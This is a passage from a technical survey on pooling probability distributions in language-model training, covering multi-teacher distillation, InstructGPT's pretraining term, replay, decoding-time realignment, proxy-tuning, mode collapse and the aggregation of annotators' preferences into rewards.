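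A teacher that is confidently wrong has the opposite effect. The linear pool still gives the correct answer at least 89.1% of the time, because the expert alone contributes 0.9 × 0.99. The logarithmic pool has no such minimum, although a bad teacher with a weight of only 0.1 must give the correct answer a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ to lower the pool's probability to 50%. Probabilities this small are common for long responses. If each of 100 tokens in the correct response is 1.5 times less likely under the teacher than its counterpart in a wrong response, the correct response as a whole is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times less likely.

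The logarithmic pool also has a problem with response length, because it does not preserve marginalisation. Suppose the expert chooses the right first token 99% of the time. After the right token, it gives nearly all its probability to one option at each step, and after the wrong token it splits its probability equally between two. The other teacher, again with weight 0.1, splits its probability equally between two options at every step. Under the linear pool, the right first token has a probability of 94.1% at any length. Under the logarithmic pool, it has a probability of 98.4% for one-token responses, 85% for 40 tokens and 11% for 100 tokens. The probability falls with length because the teachers agree on the many continuations of the wrong token, which together outweigh the few good continuations of the right one.

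This reversal happens only if training accounts for how each token affects all later ones. If the software only compares next-token distributions at each point and ignores that effect, the target is a separate logarithmic pool at every token, and the right first token keeps its 98.4%.

Di and colleagues suggest treating the initial student as one more teacher. This is exact if the loss includes a KL penalty for moving away from the initial student, but not if the initial student is only the starting point for training.

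The distance between student and teacher also affects how closely training approaches either target. Huang and colleagues show that when the two match, the on-policy gradient is zero on every sample, while the sample-based gradient is zero only on average and so adds noise. When they are far apart, the on-policy gradient can be much noisier, because the student produces text to which the teacher assigns almost no probability.

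### An experiment with three specialist teachers

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained experts for different domains and then used them as teachers in on-policy distillation for a released model. The distillation minimised a weighted sum of KL(π‖expert), whose target is a logarithmic pool wherever several experts have positive weight. Other developers send each prompt to a single teacher, so there is no pooling on any one prompt. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this version, in which a routing function picks the teacher for the prompt's domain.

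*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2026) compares several ways of weighting teachers. The teachers were three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that had gone through reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and following instructions. The original model then learned from all three on 7,458 prompts. The table gives average scores over five runs, except in the first and last rows, which involve no distillation.

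| Weights on the teachers | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student at the start) | 17.02 | 15.97 | 41.66 | 24.89 |
| One third each | 20.14 | 18.67 | 45.04 | 27.95 |
| One teacher per prompt, by domain label | 22.58 | 20.48 | 47.49 | 30.18 |
| New weights at every token | 21.91 | 20.67 | 47.56 | 30.04 |
| Matching teacher answers directly | 22.50 | 21.34 | 47.73 | 30.52 |

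Pooling with equal weights closed just over half of the gap between the student and the matching teachers. One likely reason is that the logarithmic pool weakens whatever only one member has learned, just as it weakens private evidence. If only the mathematics teacher has multiplied the odds of one token against another by eight, the pool multiplies them by two.

The weights in the fourth row depend on how far each teacher's next-token preferences have moved from the original model's, relative to that teacher's usual movement. The method used no domain labels, but it gave the teacher that matched the domain an average weight of 0.69 in mathematics, 0.65 in code and 0.99 in instructions. These weights change with context, as a linear pool's do, but a linear pool's weights depend on how likely each teacher was to have written the text. When Sun and colleagues based the weights on other measures,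 including the teacher's likelihood, overall scores fell by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Their experiment did not include a student trained on the teachers' own samples, so it does not compare the logarithmic pool with the linear one.

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

OpenAI added the pretraining term in InstructGPT's objective to repair a side effect of RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), RLHF had made the model worse at several public language tests. The researchers therefore maximised

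E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖p) + γ E[log π(text)],

where the last average runs over pretraining text. They set β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response the model generated.

Suppose the pretraining text contains the same prompt as the feedback, with responses distributed as p. The last term then equals −γ KL(p‖π) plus a constant, and the optimum satisfies

π(y) ∝ p(y) exp[r(y)/β + γp(y)/(βπ(y))].

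This is neither a linear nor a logarithmic pool, because π appears on both sides. Without the pretraining term, it reduces to the RLHF optimum. Without the penalty KL(π‖p), it becomes π(y) = γp(y)/(c − r(y)) for some constant c. Huang and colleagues also derive this form, which resembles GRPO's. The pretraining term keeps every response in the text from disappearing. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, adding the term with γ = 0.1 raises the probability of the harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.8%.

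The prompts probably overlapped little, since customers' instructions rarely occur word for word in web text. The optimum is the usual RLHF product on an instruction that never occurs there, and the pretraining distribution on ordinary text. The combined loss then trains one network toward two separate targets without pooling them on any single prompt.

This separation may also explain why the pretraining term worked better than a stronger KL penalty. The penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term covers other kinds of text. Adding the pretraining term reversed the losses on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, with little effect on the reward. Raising β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored those scores. The researchers had also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised stage before RLHF, so the p in their penalty was already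 approximately a linear pool wherever the prompts overlapped.

### Replay today

Replay, the reuse of earlier training data, is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). In supervised finetuning, replay defines a linear pool whose weights are each source's share of the data, subject to the same limits on prompts. If the base model p generates the replayed text, as in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), then p is itself a member of the pool, and the developer doesn't need the original data.

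Replay has benefits that the linear pool does not predict. Kotha and Liang, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), found that it reduced forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports that it also let models learn the new task from as little as half the data. A larger λ lowers the new task's weight in the optimum, so the gain must come from how training proceeds with limited data. Similarly, *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that small models that learned English and then Spanish normally forgot more English at high learning rates, but with replay they could learn Spanish quickly without that loss.

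Replay also works in reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) added earlier successful responses to GRPO, which reduced the performance losses in mathematics and coding that the models did not later recover. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that when training minimises KL(π‖target), replay can leave the target unchanged if the target includes the old behaviour and the developer reweights the replayed samples to offset their extra frequency. Replay then helps by keeping old behaviour in the training batches. With 5% replay, more than 96% of batches of 64 contain at least one example of the old behaviour, however rare it has become in the model's own responses. If the developer skips the reweighting and trains on the stored responses as demonstrations, the loss gains a KL(data‖π) term and has the same hybrid form as InstructGPT's.

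## Combining a base and a tuned model at generation time

Finetuning produces a single network with the pooling weights fixed. A developer who keeps both the base and tuned models can instead combine them during generation and change those weights without retraining. One reason to do this is to get more varied answers. According to *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a tuned model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to produce very similar answers, while its base model produces varied but worse ones.

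### Adding logits

Because the softmax exponentiates and normalises the logits, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. Let z_p(a) and z_π(a) be the logits that the base and tuned models give token a after the same text, and let λ be the weight on the tuned model. Then

(1 − λ)z_p(a) + λz_π(a) = log[p(a)^(1−λ) π(a)^λ] + constant.

Taking a weighted average of the two models' logits and applying the softmax gives the logarithmic pool of their next-token distributions, because the softmax removes the constant by which each model's logits differ from its log-probabilities. If the base model makes one token 16 times as probable as another, and the tuned model makes the second 4 times as probable as the first, averaging their logits with equal weights makes the first twice as probable as the second.

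### The pool as a different KL penalty

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that λ can stand in for the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. If the tuned model is the RLHF optimum at penalty β, it is proportional to p exp(r/β). Pooling it with the base model over whole responses gives

p^(1−λ) × [p exp(r/β)]^λ = p exp(λr/β),

up to normalisation, which is the RLHF optimum at penalty β/λ. Giving the two models equal weight has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

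In the earlier three-response example, the base model gave the harmful answer 30% of the time, and RLHF at β = 0.1 reduced this to 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The equal-weight logarithmic pool of these two models gives the harmful answer about once in 700 million responses, while their linear pool gives it 15% of the time. Even with a tenth of the weight on the tuned model, the logarithmic pool gives it 0.85% of the time. Weights below zero or above one extrapolate beyond the two models and can strengthen the effect of tuning or undo it.

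This is a strict logarithmic pool of p and π, so it preserves unanimity and is externally Bayesian. It can also be written as a combination of p and the human-feedback distribution h with weights 1 and λ/β, which sum to more than one for any positive λ.

The same algebra works for several rewards. If a developer tunes one copy of the base model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both with penalty β, the equal-weight logarithmic pool of the two copies is the RLHF optimum for the average of the two rewards.

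The equivalence depends on the penalty being KL(π‖p), so it fails for GRPO. In the two-answer example with groups of two, the base model gave the losing answer a probability of 90%. GRPO reduced this to 3.6% with β = 0.04, and would reduce it to 7.1% with β = 0.08. But an equal-weight logarithmic pool of the base model and the β = 0.04 model gives that answer 37%.

### Tokens and whole responses

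Pooling whole responses requires summing over every possible response, which takes far too much computation. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore approximate it by pooling the next-token distributions and normalising after every token.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and both models start with "Sorry" half the time and "Sure" half the time. After "Sorry", both always complete the refusal. After "Sure", the base model continues harmfully 99% of the time and safely 1% of the time, and the tuned model does the reverse. The table shows the equal-weight logarithmic pools.

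| Response | Base model | Tuned model | Pooled token by token | Pooled as whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry", refusal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.834 |
| "Sure", safe answer | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| "Sure", harmful answer | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Two responses begin with "Sure", and each model gives almost no probability to a different one, so the whole-response pool rarely produces either. The token-by-token pool chooses "Sure" half the time because both models give that token a probability of one half. It must then choose one of the two continuations, because normalising makes their probabilities add up to one however much the models disagree.

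In symbols, the normaliser after an opening s is

Z(s) = Σ p(a|s)^(1−λ) π(a|s)^λ,

where the sum runs over the next token a. It equals 1 if the models agree completely and shrinks as they disagree. Here it is 1 after "Sorry" and 0.199 after "Sure". The whole-response pool multiplies the score of each first token by this number, while the token-by-token pool leaves it out. As a result, pooling token by token makes the harmful answer three times as likely as retraining at penalty 2β would.

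In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared multiplying probabilities token by token with multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. They combined the distributions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions both ways. Token-by-token multiplication favoured bland completions such as "a great guy", which start with words that suit either prompt. Whole-completion multiplication favoured names such as Carl Sagan. As a check, they scored the same completions under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.96 with the whole-completion product and 0.09 with the token-by-token product.

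Their remedy is to generate several responses in parallel. Each unfinished response has a weight that accumulates the normalisers Z(s), and from time to time the program copies responses with high weights and drops those with low ones. The result approaches the whole-response pool as the number of parallel responses grows. With ten responses, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 4.6 seconds per task, compared with 1.9 seconds for token-by-token pooling and 0.3 seconds for the model alone.

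Label bias is a closely related problem from an older literature. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) explains that models normalised at every step are often poor at revising an early decision when later evidence counts against it.

### Realignment in practice

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested their approximation by training summarisers with RLHF at β = 0.1 and comparing the pooled models with models retrained at other penalties. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the two kinds of model had similar win rates against the base model. The approximation therefore seems good enough for comparing penalties, but win rates are a poor measure of errors on rare responses, which the two-token example suggests are the largest.

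They also used pooling to choose a penalty for Zephyr-7b, a public chat model that its developers had tuned with DPO at β = 0.1. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, stayed close to their peak when λ fell from 1 to 0.5, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2. Its MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, but the share of school mathematics problems it solved rose from 13% to 30%. The model had solved 36% before DPO, so in this case a stronger pull towards the base model recovered most of the lost skill.

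Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each response. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* by training a single model to match the pool. Their base was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and their tuned model was the same model after other developers trained it further on mathematics. After 200 training steps towards the equal-weight pool, the single model solved 38% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30% for the base model and 37.5% for the tuned model. The single model's reasoning was about 17% shorter than the base model's, and the tuned model's was 34% shorter.

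A pool can also outperform both members when they have different strengths. *LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty and generated the training responses from an equal-weight logit average of the model in training and a fixed supervised model. On competition mathematics, the smallest supervised model put 91% of its answers in the required format and got 39.5% right. The model trained with GRPO put 63% in the required format and got 53% right, while the pool of the two put 92% in the required format and got 67.5% right. The pool gave the most correct answers in five of nine combinations of model size and test, and the GRPO model alone did best in the other four. The GRPO model was trained as part of the pool, so two models trained separately might complement each other less well.

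### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, transfer the effect of tuning from a small model to a large one. They add the logits of the large base model and the small tuned model, then subtract those of the small base model:

z_large base + z_small tuned − z_small base.

The formula comes from DExperts, a 2021 method that steers a model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert". It multiplies the large base model's distribution by the small tuned model's and divides by the small base model's. The division corrects for a shared prior, as in the example of the two doctors. If the small tuned model is an RLHF optimum, the division leaves exp(r/β), so the result over whole responses is the optimum that RLHF would give the large model with the same reward and penalty.

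The next table shows the results for Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters in the small models and 70 billion in the large one.

| Test | Small tuned | Large base | Proxy-tuned | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

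Proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its tuned version, on average over these tests and a multiple-choice one. It gave true answers more often than the tuned version did, perhaps because direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge. The zero for toxicity needs careful interpretation because the experiment always chose the most likely token, so it could not detect toxic text that was still possible but unlikely.

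Proxy-tuning was less useful for programming. A small model already specialised in code did better alone than the proxy-tuned large models in three of four comparisons. The method also normally requires all the models to share a token vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working with bytes, and reports that a proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently beat both its base model and the small tuned model.

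### Averaging probabilities instead

Averaging the two models' probabilities gives a linear pool of their next-token distributions. Gan and Zhu compared linear and logarithmic pooling on 500 school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after supervised finetuning. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the required format, which the model never used before finetuning.

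| Weight on the tuned model | Solved, averaging logits | Solved, averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 47.2% |
| 0.6 | 47.6% | 50.6% |
| 0.8 | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

The sudden rise in the last column between 0.4 and 0.5 probably comes from always choosing the most likely token. If each model is nearly certain of a different token, the average of their probabilities favours whichever model has more than half the weight. Averaging logits also accounts for how certain each model is. Suppose the tuned model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for a formatting token and the base model gives odds of 10 to 1 against it. With a weight of 0.4 on the tuned model, the logarithmic pool gives odds of 4 to 1 for the token, while the linear pool gives it a probability of only 45%.

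Chan and colleagues point out that when whole responses are sampled from a linear pool, the pool's accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it cannot beat the best member. Gan and Zhu's probability average, however, beat both of its members, which was possible because they averaged the probabilities at every token and chose the most likely token.

Chan and colleagues also tested the two pools on five tasks with each of three models, combining two prompts for the same model with equal weights. The logarithmic pool was more accurate than the linear pool in 14 of the 15 cases and tied in the other. It was more accurate than the better of the two prompts alone in eight cases, but in none of the three that used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

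The advantage of averaging logits is less consistent outside text generation. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found that averaging logits gave the most accurate classifiers. Averaging probabilities did worst, though correcting each classifier's confidence first closed part of the gap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found no consistent advantage for logits when an AI system forecast the same question several times. In image classification, *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracies of 95.79% for averaged logits and 95.74% for averaged probabilities. The averaged probabilities were better calibrated, with an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for averaged logits.

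### Interpolating parameters

An alternative that takes less compute is to average the two networks' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run the single resulting network. If θ_p and θ_π are the parameters of the base and tuned models, the new network has parameters (1 − λ)θ_p + λθ_π.

Interpolating between the two models' parameters with weight λ approximates averaging their logits with the same weight, provided the logits change almost linearly along the line between the two sets of parameters. The approximation is exact if finetuning changed only the last layer, because the logits are a linear function of that layer's parameters. Otherwise, the main error is proportional to λ(1 − λ) and to the square of the distance between the two sets of parameters. The approximation is therefore best when finetuning changed the parameters only slightly, and worst near λ = ½.

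Averaging the parameters of two networks can fail completely if the networks were trained separately. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v returns the input unchanged when u = v = 1 and also when u = v = −1. Averaging the outputs of these two networks therefore returns the input too, but averaging their parameters gives u = v = 0, which makes the output always zero.

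When Liu, Guo and colleagues interpolated Zephyr's parameters instead of its logits, the method worked but lowered performance. Kiss and colleagues trained image classifiers separately, then aligned them by reordering their neurons. Moving the parameters a tenth of the way from one network to the other raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Close to either network, accuracy varied much as it did when they averaged logits, but the logits changed in a substantially different direction. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that interpolating parameters has produced the logarithmic pool.

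## What happens to minority preferences and rare answers

When the RLHF optimum is written as a ratio between two responses a and b, the normalising constant cancels, leaving

log[π(a)/π(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β.

The tuned model's log-odds between two answers are the base model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to explain why tuned models give less varied answers than their base models.

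If two responses have the same reward, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the last term is zero and the optimal tuned model keeps the base model's ratio of their probabilities. For example, if the base model produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the tuned model does too, however small β is.

When β is small, even a slight difference in reward makes the higher-reward response nearly certain. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. If two responses are equally likely under the base model, the odds become e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1, in favor of the one with the higher reward.

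When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, β determines which is more likely. They are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in base log-probability. In one simulation, common responses had a reward of 0.75, and others that were 6.7 times rarer had a reward of 1. The two types should therefore be equally likely at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13, and the more likely type did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. This value differs between pairs of responses, so a single β cannot balance many answers at once.

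### Whether the choice of divergence causes the collapse

A language model π is flexible enough to match a target distribution with many peaks, so the variety of its answers depends on whether the target has them. Textbooks often call KL(π‖target) "mode-seeking", because minimising it can leave π on one peak of the target, and KL(target‖π) "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these labels fit cases where π is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. The labels are therefore not a good reason to expect a penalty of KL(p‖π) to preserve variety in a language model.

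With the penalty KL(p‖π), the optimum is βp(y)/(Λ − r(y)) for some constant Λ, the same form as with InstructGPT's pretraining term alone. Responses with equal rewards again keep their ratio from the base model. Unequal rewards have a milder effect than under KL(π‖p). In the example with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the lower-scoring response keeps a probability of about 0.5% instead of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A probability of 0.5% adds almost no variety, but it would matter a great deal if the response were harmful, as with GRPO's stationary policy.

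Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the collapse to the direction of the divergence. They argue that GRPO in effect minimises KL(π‖target) for a target that has shrunk to the highest-scoring response. But with such a target, minimising any divergence would concentrate the model on that response. Their method uses a broader target for each group of sampled responses, the softmax of the rewards, and penalises squared differences between this target and the model's relative probabilities. On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems, it scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with GRPO's 40.1%. This result supports using a broader target, but it cannot show that the direction of the divergence caused the collapse, because the method changed both.

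### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target through the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold above which a response counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the base model finds most likely, z, as an anchor. It then replaces the reward of every good response y with

r(z) + β log[p(z)/p(y)].

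Substituting this reward into the RLHF optimum cancels p(y), so every good response gets the same unnormalised score, p(z) exp(r(z)/β). Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards. The base model still helps suppress bad responses but no longer influences the choice among good ones. Its low probabilities for strange responses therefore no longer protect against reward model errors. If the reward model wrongly approves a bizarre response that the base model would produce once in a trillion attempts, the new target makes that response as likely as the best answer.

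In the first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the standard runs collapsed to a single number, while many MARA runs produced both about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured. The log-odds identity cannot explain a run that settles on 2, so chance during training must also contribute to the collapse.

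They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model and tested it on creative questions. RLOO, one of the methods in the table, resembles GRPO but compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Method | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
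| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with KL(π‖p) | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with KL(p‖π) | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The figures in the last column have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the 4.62 is clearly different from the others. By one measure, the answers from all four tuned models varied less in meaning than the base model's. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules with the same number of evaluations, but their structures were not clearly more varied.

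### Preference collapse

Sometimes variety matters because people disagree. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, the only possible answers are "tea" and "coffee", and 60% of people prefer "tea". A model that reflected the population would suggest tea 60% of the time. The table shows how often the RLHF optimum suggests it.

| Base model suggests tea | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
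| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

The result is 60% only when the base model is evenly split and β = 1. If the base model favours coffee, the majority's choice can become the less likely answer, and if β is small, the minority's choice nearly disappears. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They point out that it can happen even if the reward describes the population perfectly, and that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same general family does not prevent it. They also cite work by Santurkar and others in which language models often gave over 99% of their probability to the dominant opinion.

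Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the base model usually favoured one response overwhelmingly, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect length is the cause. If each extra token has a probability of one half, a response 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. Such pairs probably exaggerate the loss of minority opinions, because many long responses can express the same opinion and together be fairly common.

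One proposed remedy is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus and maximise E[r(y)] + H(π). As shown for RLHF, the average reward contains the term −H(π), which this bonus cancels. Only −KL(π‖h) remains, so the optimum is π = h.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that this is essentially the only bonus that works. Let R(π) be a bonus that depends on a response's probability. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. If the optimum is h, then r equals log π plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

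R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only a constant to the average, so the remaining term is the entropy, with a weight of one.

Removing the base model from the pool can lead to unreadable output, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and a reward model trained on real responses does not reliably give them low scores. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with the entropy bonus alone, its text became unreadable. Its perplexity (the inverse of a typical token's probability) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore kept the KL penalty for responses whose base probability falls below a threshold and used the entropy bonus for the rest.

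To test this version, they measured the KL divergence between the model's split over pairs of responses and the reward model's split. With β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The splits were clearly closer but still far from matching. Llama's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its average response grew from 108 tokens to 254.

Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, and the earlier three-response example shows why. Matching h exactly would raise the refusal's probability from 14% under RLHF with β = 1 to 49%, its share under h. But it would also give the harmful answer its 1% share, whereas RLHF with a small β almost eliminates that answer.

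### Merging annotators into one reward

Matching h helps minorities only if h represents them, and h itself is the product of an earlier merger, of many annotators into one reward. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose asking each annotator i for a probability vector Pᵢ over the possible answers and pooling these vectors directly. Their family of pools is

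pool(a) ∝ [Σᵢ Pᵢ(a)^α]^(1/α).

With equal weights, α = 1 gives the linear pool, and the limit as α approaches zero gives the logarithmic pool. As α goes to minus infinity, each answer's score approaches the lowest probability any annotator gives it. If annotator i's reward for answer a is log Pᵢ(a), the logarithmic pool is the softmax of the average reward, so a developer who averages separate reward models is already pooling the annotators logarithmically.

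The choice of α also determines how much an annotator can gain by lying. In an example from Park and colleagues, one annotator gives the first of two answers 60% and everybody else gives it 20%. The lowest-probability rule gives the first answer one third, but if the dissenter reports 87% instead, it gives 60%, however many other annotators there are. With ten annotators, the linear pool gives the first answer 24%, and the dissenter cannot raise that above 28% by lying. The logarithmic pool gives it 23%, but the dissenter can raise that to 53% by claiming to favour the answer by a million to one. Park and colleagues suggest charging annotators for the harm that their reports do to others, which makes honest reporting the best strategy in their model.

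Most developers instead fit one Bradley–Terry reward to everybody's comparisons. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, the fitted rewards give h = (0.38, 0.51, 0.11). B comes first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to both alternatives, because an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total share of wins, a voting method called the Borda count. B wins 70% of its comparisons overall (40% against A and 100% against C), while A wins 60%.

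If C were not an option, A would have the higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes this dependence on which options are included as a particular problem for language models, since a sample of responses may contain many near-copies of one answer.

### Axioms for merging preferences

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judge such mergers by two axioms from voting theory. One of them, pairwise majority consistency, applies when the majority preferences on every pair of answers combine into a single ranking, and it requires the reward to follow that ranking. The fit above violates this axiom, since the majorities rank A first, B second and C third. This may not be a fault, because B is the only answer that nobody ranks last.

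Pareto optimality is harder to dispute. It requires that if every annotator prefers a to b, then a has the higher reward. Bradley–Terry satisfies this axiom when each response can have any reward and annotators compare every pair equally often. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. Their theorem also covers other common convex losses.

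Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single annotator. In a version of their example, responses a, b and c have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator weights the features by 0.5 and 1, so the true rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.005. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must sum to one. The loss is then lowest with weights close to (1, 0), because the large differences between a and the other two responses affect it far more than the tiny difference between b and c. The fitted reward of c is about −0.01, which ranks c below b even though the annotator prefers c. Disagreements among several annotators can have the same effect as this limit on the weights, because a large difference in fitted reward produces a high loss whenever an annotator has the opposite preference.

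Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They show that it holds for linear rewards in an idealised data set whose comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly. Ge and colleagues instead construct a voting rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm with fewer violations than Bradley–Terry. The problem may be rare with human annotators, since large groups are seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the voters.

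### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the single reward with a trained model of P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the language model, and voting theorists call it a maximal lottery.

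With a KL penalty for each player, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(R(y)/β), where R(y) = Σ π(y′) P(y ≻ y′).

R(y) is the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from π. Since R(y) is a sum over responses y′, exp(R(y)/β) is a product of factors exp(P(y ≻ y′)), each raised to the power π(y′)/β. The solution is therefore a logarithmic pool whose weights depend on the policy, but they sum to 1 + 1/β, as in RLHF, instead of the usual 1. The training algorithm also uses a logarithmic pool, because it compares the model's responses with those drawn from a normalised geometric mixture of the model and the base model.

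The next table shows the result of each method for the population that splits 60 to 40 between the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, assuming the base model assigns equal probability to the three answers.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of annotators' first choices | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Preference matching (h) | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Nash learning, β = 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
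| Nash learning, β close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the inventors of Nash learning argued that it can yield more diverse responses than reward-based methods. This happens when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if three equal groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer gets a probability of one third. But if one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning gives it all the probability as β approaches zero, even if the majorities are narrow.

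A response's win rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how strongly the feedback can suppress a bad response. In the three-response example, Nash learning with β = 0.1 gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.0035, compared with 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ under RLHF. Stronger suppression would require a smaller β, which would also make minority answers less likely.

### Models that learn from one another

Preferences can also merge while several models train. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies agents that each have their own preference data and can observe some of the other agents. In each round, an agent multiplies a reference distribution by exp(R(y)/β), where R(y) is now the probability that y beats a response drawn from a challenger distribution. The reference and the challenger can each stay fixed or be a pool of the distributions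 the agent observes.

The pooled reference is a logarithmic pool, and the pooled challenger is a linear pool. Vojnović derives both from one objective, which averages KL penalties and win rates over the observed agents. Averaging the penalties gives the logarithmic pool, as in the earlier derivation. The linear pool arises because the average of the win rates against several distributions equals the win rate against their linear pool.

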